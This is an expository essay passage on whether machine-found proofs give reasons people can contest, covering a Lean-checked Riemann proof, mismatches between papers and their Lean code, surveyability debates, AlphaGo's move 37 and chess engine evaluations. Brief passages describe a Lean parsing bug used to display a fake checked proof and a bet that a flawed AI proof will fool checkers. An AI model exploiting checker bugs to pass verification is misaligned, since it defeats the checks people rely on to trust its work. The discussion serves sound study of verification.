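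The Riemann proof passed Lean's kernel, nanoda, con-leche, a Rust translation of con-leche, and several checkers by outside contributors. On the first day, the versions of con-leche and its translation that came with Lean gave no verdict because they did not support one type of definition in the proof. A newer version of con-leche accepted it in 3 minutes and 15 seconds. On 25 November, Luke Sernau of Anthropic, with colleagues and Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all six kernels that ship with Lean accepted the rewritten proof too.

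The communities also ran their checks on an exported copy of the proof, which malicious code in the original files could not affect. This precaution guards against faults outside the kernel. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes such a fault in a Lean function that cuts up text. Ilunga's team used it to make a nonsensical few-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem appear on screen with the blue ticks of a checked proof.

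A proof could now fool every checker at once only if programs written by different people in different languages had matching faults. Even so, *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a post on the forum LessWrong, bets that within a year a flawed AI-generated proof will pass Comparator and take experts at least 48 hours to expose. The bet covers both bugs and misstated theorems. A misstatement looks like the easier way to win, because some theorems need many lines of definitions. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

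### When the paper and the code differ

Most machine-found theorems come with a written proof, a Lean proof or both. When there are both, readers should check that they prove the same theorem. In OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026, Buzzard counts 722 papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Of the 290 theorems that come with code, around 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. Paper 194, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean file is instead Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Buzzard calls impressive.

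OpenAI never claimed otherwise. Buzzard's impression is that the company published before some of the formal proofs were finished. But a reader who sees "Lean" beside the title could easily conclude that a computer has confirmed the headline result. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reviewed the release four days later, when nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, Buzzard wrote that people had still not run the tests systematically, though he had no reason to think they would fail.

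OpenAI has since retracted three of the papers because of a sign error. None of the three had Lean code, but this is only weak evidence in favour of certificates. Since 55% of the papers had no code, three papers chosen at random would all lack it about one time in six.

Even when the formal statement is right, the formal proof may differ from the one in the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, start with a school-level example. The theorem is that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is −1 or more. They gave a chatbot a proof that factorises the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The factorisation is wrong, since it gives −1 instead of 1 when *x* is 0. The chatbot replaced it with the correct one, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and Lean accepted the result. This certifies the theorem but not the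 argument the chatbot was given.

The cause is how AI systems produce formal proofs. Hales describes an AI reading a paper and writing out the formal proof, but Bastounis and colleagues point out that in practice the AI keeps revising its code until Lean accepts it. Lean checks whether the code proves the theorem, but it cannot check whether the code follows the paper's argument. If that argument is faulty, the AI can succeed only by finding a different one.

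They found such differences in a much more important proof. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in a finite time, and published a paper and a Lean proof. One lemma in the paper limits how large the solution *N*⁻¹*F* of an auxiliary equation can be, given a known function *F*. The closest estimate in the Lean code is different:

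$$\text{paper: } \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le C_m \|F\|_{C^{m+4}} \qquad\qquad \text{Lean: } \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le K_m \|F\|_{C^{m+5}}$$

The left side of each measures the size of the solution and its derivatives up to order *m*, while *C*ₘ and *K*ₘ are constants that don't depend on *F*. The paper claims that controlling four further derivatives of *F* is enough, but the Lean code requires five, so its result is weaker. In a second example, a bound on pressure, both the formula and the proof method differ from the paper's.

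Bastounis and colleagues say they are not calling OpenAI's written proof wrong. Their examples do not undermine the theorem either, because Lean accepted a proof that uses five derivatives and does not rely on the claim about four. They conclude that the written proof needs the same peer review as any other, because the Lean code does not verify it.

They also argue that, in general, faithful translation from ordinary language is harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve in every case. That rules out a perfect translator for all possible texts, but it gives little indication of how often translation fails for an ordinary paper. The two Navier–Stokes examples are better evidence, and they needed careful comparison by hand.

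The reason a reader can follow can therefore differ from the reason that was certified. Suppose a mathematician studies OpenAI's paper and discovers that four derivatives are not enough. She has understood, tested and refuted a reason, but the theorem still stands because its certificate never used that reason. She is in the same position as the engineer who finds only cracked paint on the pier, when the advice to close the bridge was based on the state of the foundations.

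The Riemann proof avoided this problem because it had no written version that could differ from the code (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). People could contest the statement, whether the proof compiled, whether it matched the statement, and the checkers, but they had no explanation to contest. Whether such a proof gives anyone a reason to believe the theorem is a separate question. Explanations are now appearing. By 22 November Rubinstein had drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. It reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen further hypotheses in classical terms, none of which it proves outright. A mistake in the guide would need correcting but would not make the theorem less secure.

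## Whether a proof nobody can follow gives people a reason

Philosophers were arguing about computer proofs long before Lean existed. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map without giving two neighbouring countries the same colour. They reduced the problem to well over a thousand arrangements of countries and checked these using more than a thousand hours of computer time, a step nobody could have repeated by hand.

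### The four-colour dispute

A proof is *surveyable* if a competent person can read and follow it. Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that mathematicians had always expected proofs to be surveyable, and that Appel and Haken's proof of the four-color theorem was not. A computer had carried out one essential step, and the only reason to accept that step was that the machine and its program were reliable. People judge such reliability from experience, as they judge claims in physics. Tymoczko concluded that anyone who accepts the theorem as proved has to accept that mathematics is partly empirical.

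Tymoczko imagined a community of Martian mathematicians with one genius, Simon. At first Simon publishes ordinary proofs. His later proofs are too long for anyone else to follow, and eventually the Martians accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. Tymoczko thought that "the computer says" has the same form, and that people accept it because they have evidence that computers are reliable.

Paul Teller replied in *Computer Proof* (1980) that people need a proof to be surveyable in order to check it, but that surveyability isn't part of what makes it a proof. On this view, Appel and Haken changed the method of checking proofs without changing the concept of proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker, in *The Four-Color Theorem and Mathematical Proof* (1980), denied that the empirical element was new, since any proof with a calculation already relies on the belief that the calculation was done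 correctly.

Tyler Burge argued in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998) that someone who accepts a theorem from a computer's output can have *a priori* warrant for it, meaning a justification that doesn't come from sense experience. Someone working through a long proof needs eyes to read it and memory to keep track of it, but facts about eyes and memory are not grounds for the theorem. Similarly, a person may need to read the computer's output to learn the theorem without facts about the computer being part of the justification. In his view, people are entitled to accept what a seemingly rational source presents as true unless they have a reason to doubt it, and they don't first need statistics on how often computers make mistakes.

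The false Collatz disproof that Lean accepted in July 2026 is awkward for Burge, because people found out whether the checker was sound by testing a particular program. Burge could answer that the bug was the kind of reason for doubt that cancels the entitlement to trust the checker. But this dispute is about whether people's justification for trusting a checker is a priori or empirical, and settling it either way wouldn't help them contest a proof they can't follow.

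### Does a proof need readers?

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, bring the old worry to the Riemann hypothesis. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Proofs are special because they give *non-testimonial* reasons. In principle a person can go back and check a proof alone, without taking anybody's word for it.
2. A proof can do this only if people can understand it and share its ideas with one another.
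3. People cannot follow the Riemann proof, which exists as Lean code.
4. The Riemann proof therefore doesn't give people the kind of reason that makes proofs special.

De Toffoli and Duede admit that the proofs mathematicians write are often incomplete and contain small mistakes, and that many people see formal proofs as the ideal. They think the large number of machine-made formal proofs may lead mathematicians to choose a different ideal.

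The weakness in this argument is the phrase "in principle". In principle, one person could check the Lean proof too, because every step follows explicit rules. At one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, this would take about 16 years. If that counts, then people can check a proof without understanding its ideas, and the argument fails. If it doesn't count, some famous human proofs don't meet the standard either. In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind gives the example of the classification of finite simple groups, which runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb.

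De Toffoli and Duede could reply that different people understand different parts of the classification and can explain them to one another. That is a real difference, but it depends on how long people have had to study a proof. The compact version of the Riemann proof, posted five days after the original, would take less than a month to read at the same pace. (The pace is generous, since one line of Lean can call up an automatic procedure that carries out many steps.)

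The opposing view is that a checked formal proof gives people a reason to accept its conclusion even if nobody understands the proof. This view has a respectable precedent. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, recalls David Hilbert's definition of a proof as a list of formal statements. Each statement *B* must be an axiom or follow from two earlier statements, *A* and "*A* implies *B*". The definition doesn't mention readers. Nesterov adds that mathematicians don't write this way, and calls the absolute objectivity they claimed on the basis of this definition "a convenient lie".

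In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) also separates having a proof from understanding it. Brian Conrad, a Stanford mathematician, had told the *New York Times* that it was "frankly completely outrageous" for Alpöge to release a proof he did not fully understand. Persiflage asks whether Alpöge should have thrown it in the trash instead. In the past a proof could exist only if its author understood it, and Persiflage thinks Conrad's complaint belongs to that time.

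In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, takes a position between the two camps. The essay came out a week before the Riemann proof and is about OpenAI's October results. Friedman believes theorems that Lean has verified, but he calls this "basically an appeal to authority" and says he won't know the results are true until he has studied them himself.

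Friedman draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a skeptic who resists every claim until forced to accept it. When Lean does the skeptic's job mechanically, people lose the understanding that comes from doing it themselves. Friedman borrows an example from the mathematician David Bessis. Someone who doubts that a straight line crosses a circle at most twice can try to picture a third crossing. They will fail, and the attempt will convince them. Being told that Lean has accepted the statement would not give them that understanding.

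Most people who believe the Riemann hypothesis today rely on authority, because they have read that experts checked it. That description is less accurate for somebody who has run the checker, Lean. People trust an authority, or a chess engine's next move, because of a good record. But Lean's acceptance depends on the steps of this particular proof, and a single invalid step should have made Lean reject it. Somebody who runs Lean still has to trust the checker, as Tymoczko said, but not anyone's reputation.

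### Assurance, explanation and objection

Someone who says that the Riemann proof gives them no reason to believe the theorem might mean that they lack assurance that it is true, that they don't know why it is true, or that they have no way to object to a particular step.

The proof does give people assurance, because several independent checkers have accepted it and its individual steps have had more scrutiny than those of almost any published proof. According to Torres's summary, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected the proof to stand because a Lean certificate is the strongest check available.

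It supplies much less knowledge of why the theorem is true. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Kevin Buzzard four days after the release: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". But the outline is already partly readable. According to *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, an online map of the argument, the hard part is to show that a certain combination of sums over prime numbers, *G*, stays below a ceiling:

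$$G(x) \le x^{\frac{1}{2} + 9\varepsilon} \quad \text{for every } x \text{ from } Y \text{ to } Y^{3/2}$$

ε can be any small positive number, and there are suitable ranges that start at arbitrarily large values of *Y*. If the zeta function had a zero with real part 0.6, *G* would reach roughly *x*^0.6 somewhere in these ranges. But with ε = 0.01 the bound is only *x*^0.59, so there can be no such zero. The same argument excludes every zero with real part above ½. The zeta function's symmetry pairs each nontrivial zero to the left of ½ with one to the right, so there are none on the left either.

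A student of number theory can follow and question that much. Nearly all the difficulty is in why the ceiling holds, which remains obscure. The proof builds chains of about √*x* steps, each of which carries information from one kind of mathematical object to another, and combines these chains with several advanced theories. So people now know that the Riemann hypothesis is true because the ceiling holds, but they don't yet have a good explanation of the ceiling.

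A trained person can object to any step of the proof, because the Lean code states every step explicitly. The objection will fail unless the checker has a fault, since Lean has already checked the step. The step is still contestable, because people can contest a reason even if it turns out to be sound. If a bridge is closed because of a crack in a pier, an engineer who inspects the pier and finds the crack is real has contested the reason for the closure, and the reason held up.

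The full Riemann proof is not a contestable reason, because people don't understand it. It meets the other conditions, since it bears on whether the theorem is true, the verdict actually rests on it, and an invalid step would defeat it and make the certificate worthless.

### From five pages to 17 million lines

Machine-found proofs vary widely in how well people understand them. In Tao's ranking, which put the Riemann proof last, the best understood result was a proof that solutions of the Euler equations for fluids can blow up. It came with a paper that people could read. Next was a similar result for the Navier–Stokes equations. Its general strategy was clearly to build an approximate solution numerically and then show that an exact one lies nearby, but somebody still had to write the paper properly.

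Two other results from the same few weeks fall near the readable end of this range. The invariant subspace problem is roughly whether every well-behaved linear transformation of a certain infinite-dimensional space keeps some smaller part of the space within itself, as the rotation of a globe keeps its axis in place. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a counterexample in a five-page paper signed by Claude, which the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras describes in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026). The paper is short enough for a specialist to examine the whole argument. A doubter could also refute the counterexample by finding a smaller part of the space that the transformation does keep within itself.

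The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture concerns how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones at answering yes-or-no questions about most random inputs. An AI system at the startup Physical Superintelligence proved it in early November. Aaronson wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it.

Proof assistants have accepted the invariant subspace, Aaronson–Ambainis and Riemann proofs, so we can be about equally sure that all three are correct. Experts who doubt either of the first two can dispute its ideas, but with the Riemann proof they mostly have to question the software that checked it.

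The Riemann proof would have been too hard for people to follow even in English. According to Torres, Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take nearly seven years to read at 100 pages a day. The proof also draws on many fields. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador used AI to sort mathematics into 35 fields and found steps of the proof in 12 of them, more fields than any of the four other proofs on the map covered. Zador is not a mathematician and warns that the sorting was automatic, but few people are expert in so many fields, however the fields are counted.

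Some of the length is avoidable, because a proof gets shorter when it establishes a general fact once and reuses it. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, estimates that AI-written formal proofs achieve 31% of the compression available to them, compared with 73% for Mathlib, a library written mostly by people. Rewriting the Riemann proof showed that much of it could be cut. Even so, Dehaye (2026), in *News from the front lines of AI disruption*, reports that the longer, more readable edition was still about 480,000 lines after more than 2,000 further edits. Dehaye thinks that shortening it much further will take a new idea.

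### A readable proof that failed

On the day Alpöge released his proof, Vakil (2026), in *Hurried Announcement*, posted a draft proof of the same hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo. The draft was 940 pages long and written without AI. Conrad had been reading it closely for months, and Vakil wrote that it was looking good so far.

Three hours after the draft's release, theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user with experience of the subject, said that the last appendix, about 100 pages long, could be far shorter because much of it was standard material. Torres reports that about eight hours after the release, Vakil added that several people had found problems with the help of AI models. Persiflage, who already doubted the draft, was wary of these reports because ChatGPT often raises serious objections to mistakes that are easy to fix.

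The draft turned out to have a fatal gap. According to McBurnett, about ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. They also showed that the whole argument depended on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself, so the argument gave no independent reason to believe the hypothesis.

People could object to Masullo's proof but not to Alpöge's mainly because Masullo's draft had mistakes to find. Lean would have rejected Alpöge's proof if it had contained mistakes like those. Masullo's proof was also the readable one, which helped the person who recognised the material in the appendix. But months of careful human reading had left Vakil optimistic, while AI models raised problems within hours and the translation into Lean exposed the gap. The objectors needed explicit claims that they could test, and a Lean file has those as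 well.

Readability matters more after someone has raised an objection. Masullo and his readers can see which step failed, discuss whether anything could replace it, and keep the parts that work. If a line in a 17-million-line file were rejected, people would get an error message, but perhaps nobody would know what the line was for.

### What a readable account would add

In his July 2026 lecture *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) divided solving a problem into five stages. Somebody generates a proof, verifies it, and explains it clearly. Other mathematicians then digest and accept it, and finally the result becomes part of the standard theory, with what Tao calls "its right proof rather than its first proof". AI has sped up generation and verification far more than the other stages, so proofs are accumulating faster than people can absorb them.

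Tao warned that a major result might soon have a verified proof that nobody understood well enough to explain, and four months later one did. His rule of thumb is that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He considers a proof that no human can explain incomplete, even if a computer has verified it. This rule is about what mathematicians should value, and Tao doesn't suggest that such a theorem might be false.

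In September Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, made a similar case in a declaration that Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The Chinese business outlet 第一财经 sets out their reasoning in *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026). Famous problems used to be good measures of progress because solving one usually required a new insight, which others then simplified until students could learn it. Solving problems was a proxy for understanding, but AI companies now treat it as the goal. The signatories also complained that companies announce solutions too quickly for anyone to extract the new ideas or credit earlier work.

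Nguyen, responding to this declaration, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding. But he thinks that what counts as understanding changes over time, and that it isn't necessarily a fault if a machine's proof needs a whole village of mathematicians to interpret it. Such a group has quickly formed around the Riemann proof. McBurnett lists Rubinstein's 45-page outline of the shortened proof and Jimmie Adriazola's 73-page account, which identifies exactly which steps it takes on trust. On 1 December the number theorist Jack Thorne lectured on the proof to hundreds of people in Cambridge, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

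A good exposition would mainly supply the missing explanation of why the ceiling on *G* holds, and would add little to the theorem's certainty. It would also give people ideas to argue with, such as whether the long chains are necessary or whether a weaker assumption would do. Such objections could improve the proof without threatening the theorem. An exposition would also let the mathematical community know the result in a fuller sense. *A software infrastructure proposal for mathematical research with AI agents* (2026) points out that it is unclear what it means for a community to know something that none of its members has read.

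How well a proof is explained matters, and AI now writes much of the explanation. Tao finds that AI systems tend to dwell on trivial steps and hurry past the interesting ones. He also worries about accounts that are too polished. When human authors struggle with a step, their writing usually shows it, perhaps in an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and readers learn to slow down there. If an AI makes the hard steps read as smoothly as the easy ones, readers lose their best clue about where to look for a mistake.

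## Move 37 and chess evaluations

A Go player who doubts a program's move can only ask for the moves that would follow, and these end in another estimate of who is ahead rather than the kind of proof a mathematician can ask for. Move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol is the most famous move that people have had to judge in this way, though its reputation is greater than later analysis supports.

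### The stone that looked like a mistake

Go players take turns placing stones on the points of a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. AlphaGo played Black. At move 36 Lee placed a white stone at Q11, on the fourth line from the right edge, to claim territory on that side. Michael Redmond, a professional commentating in English, thought a more normal answer would be P7, which would have supported Black's stones in the lower right. AlphaGo played P10 instead, as Ken Regan described the next day in *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* (2016).

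P10 is diagonally next to Q11, on the side facing the centre. Players call this a *shoulder hit*, and they often use it against a stone on the third line. Using it against a stone on the fourth line broke a rule of thumb. Baker and Fan (2017), in *Innovations of AlphaGo*, quote the traditional saying that the fourth line gives influence, the third gives territory and the second gives only defeat. (*Influence* is the effect that stones have on the area around them.)

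Part of the reasoning is arithmetic. The opponent usually answers a shoulder hit by extending along the line. Each new stone on the third line secures the two points between it and the edge, and each on the fourth line secures three. The outer three lines contain 192 of the board's 361 points. A shoulder hit on a fourth-line stone therefore offers White a lot of solid territory and leaves Black only a wall facing the centre, where territory is hardest to enclose. Regan at first thought P10 was a beginner's move that would let White secure the whole right side with a stone at Q10.

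Redmond put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it, suspecting someone had relayed the wrong point. In emeraldemon's forum thread *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, one player repeated a rumour that Gu Li and other Chinese professionals had laughed at a move, apparently this one, and rated it well below top professional level. Another thought the professional Takemiya would approve, because he had played reducing moves even further from the edge. An Younggil, also a professional, called the move "a rare and intriguing shoulder hit" but Lee's reply "exquisite". Lee spent more than 15 of his remaining 95 minutes on that reply, P11.

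### What AlphaGo had computed

Google reported that a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing move 37. The figure came from AlphaGo's policy network, which had learned from about 30 million moves by strong players on an internet server. It is therefore an estimate for players of that kind, and it is hard to check because confirming so low a rate would take tens of thousands of comparable positions.

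The network's probability was only one part of the rule that AlphaGo's search used to pick moves in its simulations. The search took the move with the highest priority:

$$\text{priority} = Q + c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n}$$

*Q* is the move's average result so far. *P* is the probability the policy network assigns to the move, *N* is the total number of simulations from this position, *n* is the number of those that tried this move, and *c* is a constant, which AlphaGo's developers set to 5. The second term is a bonus that steers the search toward moves it has seldom tried.

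Suppose the search has run 10,000 simulations and is comparing a popular move with a rare one. All the figures except *c* are invented.

| | Probability *P* | Simulations *n* | Average result *Q* | Bonus | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular move | 0.4 | 6,000 | 0.10 | 0.033 | 0.133 |
| Rare move | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.025 | 0.175 |

The search tries the rare move again. If the move's average stays at 0.15, the search will keep trying it, and by the move's hundredth simulation the bonus will have shrunk to about 0.0005. A low probability delays a move's first trial, but after that the results matter far more than the probability.

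Bailey (2017), in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, reasons that move 37 must have had a very high average score to overcome its low probability. AlphaGo scored a new position partly with its value network and partly by playing a fast game to the end. The policy that chose moves in those fast games was trained on human play, so Bailey concludes that the high score must have come from the value network, which was trained on self-play. This is plausible but doesn't strictly follow, because the fast games began after the stone was on the board and, as Bailey allows, could have favoured Black too.

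Bailey also argues that the move was not inevitable. A second AlphaGo, trained in the same way, might never have explored such moves in self-play. Even the same AlphaGo could have produced different averages on a rerun, because it chose moves at random in its fast games.

The account so far covers only what caused AlphaGo to play move 37. AlphaGo's averages show that the move did well in simulations, but a player can't learn from them what is good about a stone at P10.

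### What stronger programs made of it

Hassabis, who led the team behind AlphaGo, wrote in 2026 that move 37 "proved to be decisive", because about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place. Google DeepMind calls the move "pivotal". The accounts from 2016 are much less clear. Regan wrote the day after the game that the move "did not win the game", and cited a commentary in which Lee was ahead for several stretches afterwards. Lee said that he had never felt ahead. According to the American Go E-Journal, Hassabis said at the time that AlphaGo had been confident from the midway point, although the commentators couldn't tell who was leading.

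Regan saw the difficulty at once. If the commentators disagreed with AlphaGo about who was ahead, there was nobody to ask except AlphaGo.

Move 37 can now be checked with KataGo, a free Go program that is probably much stronger than the AlphaGo that played Lee. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo would have made one other exchange of moves first and then played the same shoulder hit. David Wu, KataGo's main developer, has since said that the move is good, but that both players had other options that were about equally good. He says the evaluation hardly changes at move 37 or over the next two or three moves, so this was not the game's turning point. He also thinks Lee's reply was fine.

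Wu also reports that a recent KataGo network gives the move a probability of about 25% before any search. That is 2,500 times AlphaGo's figure, but the two measure different things, because AlphaGo's network predicted what people would play, while KataGo's learns to predict what its own search will choose. KataGo's figure does show that a program can propose move 37 without looking far ahead. Wu regards the move as intuitive and doesn't think it is fundamentally different from the surprising moves of top professionals.

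KataGo's evaluation is still only an estimate from a better player. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) could test the program against an exact solver because it used endgames, where the right answer is known. No exact solution exists for the nearly empty board at move 37. But AlphaGo's admirers can hardly dismiss KataGo's evaluation, since the best evidence for their own view is also a program's evaluation.

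The move may still have helped AlphaGo win through its effect on Lee. He lost 15 minutes over it, and in the last quarter of the game he had only a minute for each move and seemed to stumble. Regan compares this with Garry Kasparov's match against the chess computer Deep Blue, where Kasparov played well below his usual strength. Any such effect would help explain AlphaGo's victory, but it would not be evidence that P10 was right, because a bad move can also shock an opponent.

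### Can anyone explain the move?

People offered reasons for move 37 the same day. Kierulf (2016), in *AlphaGo Don't Care*, pointed to Black's earlier moves 15 and 29, near the bottom of the board. Move 15 had looked premature, but Kierulf thought move 37, a shoulder hit, made "the whole thing work", and noted that Black eventually got ten points of territory there.

A player can understand this reason, and it bears on whether the move was good. A player can also test it by removing the stone played at move 29 and using a modern program to check whether P10 is still worth playing. But nobody knows whether AlphaGo's choice depended on those two stones. If the test showed that Kierulf's explanation was wrong, the move could still be good.

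Wu doubts a better explanation is coming. He says the continuations after P10 are not complicated, and a strong player can see the shapes they lead to. The hard part is judging whether those shapes will be good for Black over the next 50 to 100 moves. He thinks this judgment rests on a general feeling for positions, which probably nobody can put into words in a practical way. Any explanation would be more likely to stop people asking than to tell them why the move works.

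This opinion comes from someone who has studied many program analyses, and it fits what others report. Baker and Fan write that influence cannot be measured exactly, and that AlphaGo's value network takes in every stone on the board at once. According to an article quoted in a forum post by Blass (2026), even top professionals do not understand all of the programs' moves, and one says it is as if the AI were "thinking in a higher dimension". But parts of a feeling may be describable even if nobody has yet put it into words.

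Another surprising AlphaGo move had a reason that was easy to state. In one game AlphaGo placed six stones along the second line, which the proverb condemns most severely, and got only four points of territory for them. Baker and Fan explain that the stones kept two groups of white stones apart, and that AlphaGo then wore down White's influence from both sides. A player can look at the board and dispute whether the groups were really separated. Breaking a famous rule does not by itself make a move inexplicable. (Whether professionals have since learned to play moves like these is a separate matter.)

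### What a chess evaluation means

Chess engines give every position a numerical score. Traditionally the unit was a pawn, so +1.00 meant White's advantage was worth about one extra pawn. Players also use *centipawns*, which are hundredths of a pawn. A user could partly check such a score by counting the pieces.

Stockfish's newer scale, on which +1.00 means a 50% chance of winning, has no such link to material. According to Stockfish's *WDL model* (win, draw, loss), that figure applies when Stockfish plays itself from a position at move 32, with the long thinking time its developers use for testing. At 0.00 both sides have the same chance of winning, but the game is almost certain to be a draw, according to the Stockfish FAQ.

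Chess players count a win as 1 point and a draw as ½, so the *expected score* is

$$E = P(\text{win}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(\text{draw})$$

At +1.00 Stockfish wins half the games and draws nearly all the others, which gives an expected score of about 0.75. The chess website Lichess uses a different conversion, which a user quotes in *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using?*:

$$\text{Win\%} = 50 + 50\left(\frac{2}{1 + e^{-0.00368208 \times \text{centipawns}}} - 1\right)$$

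At 100 centipawns this formula gives only 59%, and it doesn't reach 75% until about 300 centipawns. Both curves can be correct, because Lichess's formula describes games between people, who throw away advantages that an engine would convert, while Stockfish's scale describes games between engines.

An evaluation is therefore a forecast about particular players, and a user who disagrees with it has few specific claims to dispute. Someone who thinks +1.00 is too generous because White's king is exposed can't look up how much the network deducted for that. Besides the number, an engine can give a line of play, the sequence of moves and replies it predicts.

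### Asking "what if I reply this?"

A player who doesn't understand an engine's move can try a reply and see what the engine plays against it. Players commonly contest chess verdicts this way, and it can work very well.

In an old opening trap, each side begins by moving the pawn in front of its king two squares. White attacks Black's pawn with a knight, and Black defends it by moving the pawn on the neighboring f-file forward one square. Engines recommend that White capture the pawn with the knight anyway. To a beginner this looks like a blunder, since Black can take the knight.

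The beginner takes the knight, and White's queen gives check. Black has only two legal moves, one of which is to block with the g-pawn. If Black blocks, White's queen takes a pawn in the middle of the board and attacks Black's king and a rook in the corner at once. Black now has four legal moves, and none saves the rook. The beginner can try all four in a minute, and a fifth legal move that saved the rook would defeat the engine's reason.

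Black's other legal answer to the first check is to step forward with the king, which White's pieces then chase across the board. White is winning here too, but the demonstration takes many more moves and branches at several points, so a beginner will have to work through it patiently or accept parts on trust.

Black can also leave the knight alone and play the queen to the square in front of the king. White's knight retreats, Black's queen takes a pawn in return, and the two sides have equal material. The engine still rates White's position as better, because Black's queen is exposed and Black has weakened the squares around the king. No line of play proves that White is better, and if a beginner objects, "I don't mind having my queen there," the engine only gives another number.

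The three replies lead the engine to very different arguments about the same recommended move. A line settles an objection only when it ends in something the person can judge without the engine, such as checkmate or a lost rook. If it ends in an evaluation, the disagreement remains, but it is now about a position several moves later.

Counter-proposals can also expose replies that the engine missed. An engine that discards most moves in order to look deeper may have discarded the reply a person has in mind. Playing that reply on the board makes the engine search from the new position, and if its evaluation drops, the user can see that the objection was sound. Stockfish's score for a move normally comes from the position at the end of its main line, so refuting that line bears directly on the score. A program like AlphaGo averages over many paths, so refuting the one it displays may remove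 only a small part of the basis for its verdict.

The main limitation is that only the replies a person proposes get tested, so a successful refutation shows only that one of those replies fails. People tend to propose natural-looking moves, but if a superhuman player's move has a flaw, the only reply that exposes it may be one that hardly any human would consider. A second machine could search for that reply, which is one of the ideas behind debate.

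### Why lines do not add up to a proof

Suppose an engine claims that a move wins within five turns, whatever the opponent does. A chess position has very roughly 35 legal moves. To prove the claim, the engine needs just one good answer to each reply, but it has to cover all of the opponent's replies at each turn. The number of branches is

$$35^5 = 52{,}521{,}875$$

Someone who spent one minute on each of the 52.5 million branches, without sleeping, would need about a century. Refuting one proposed defence may take only a single branch, in which the person picks a reply at each of the five turns and the engine answers. Ten such exchanges would cover ten of those branches.

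The count exaggerates the work in some positions. Checks sharply limit the opponent's choices, as in the opening trap, where Black had two legal moves and then four. Different move orders often lead to the same position, and a chess player can dismiss many replies together, such as those that ignore a threat of checkmate. But the count usually understates the work, because most recommended moves don't win by force within five turns. For those moves, the engine would prove only that each branch leads to a position it rates highly. Showing that a move is *best* would also require comparing it with White's other moves.

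Mathematicians have studied whether a cleverer argument could always avoid this work. An ordinary chessboard has a fixed size, so they let the board grow to *n* by *n* squares, with more pieces, and ask how the difficulty of deciding who can force a win grows with *n*. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that this problem is *EXPTIME-complete*. It is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve in exponential time, and no method can solve it in time that grows as a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³ or *n*¹⁰.

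For Go, Lichtenstein and Michael Sipser proved in 1980 that the problem is *PSPACE-hard*, meaning that it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with memory that grows as a fixed power of the problem's size. J. M. Robson proved in 1983 that Go is EXPTIME-complete under the basic rule against repetition, which only forbids a player from immediately undoing the opponent's capture of a single stone. The proof doesn't carry over to stricter rules that forbid any earlier position from recurring. James Storer showed in 1983 that limiting the length of a chess game makes the problem PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is PSPACE-hard but can also be solved with that amount of memory.

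*NP* is the class of problems in which every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. The results above imply that if every winning position in generalised chess with no limit on game length had such a certificate, NP would include every problem solvable in exponential time, which hardly anyone in the field believes.

The theorems concern the hardest positions on ever larger boards. They rule out a general method that quickly decides the winner in every position, and they make it very unlikely that every win has a short proof that an engine could give. Many positions could still have short proofs, and the theorems don't show whether move 37 has one.

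### Exact verdicts that nobody can follow

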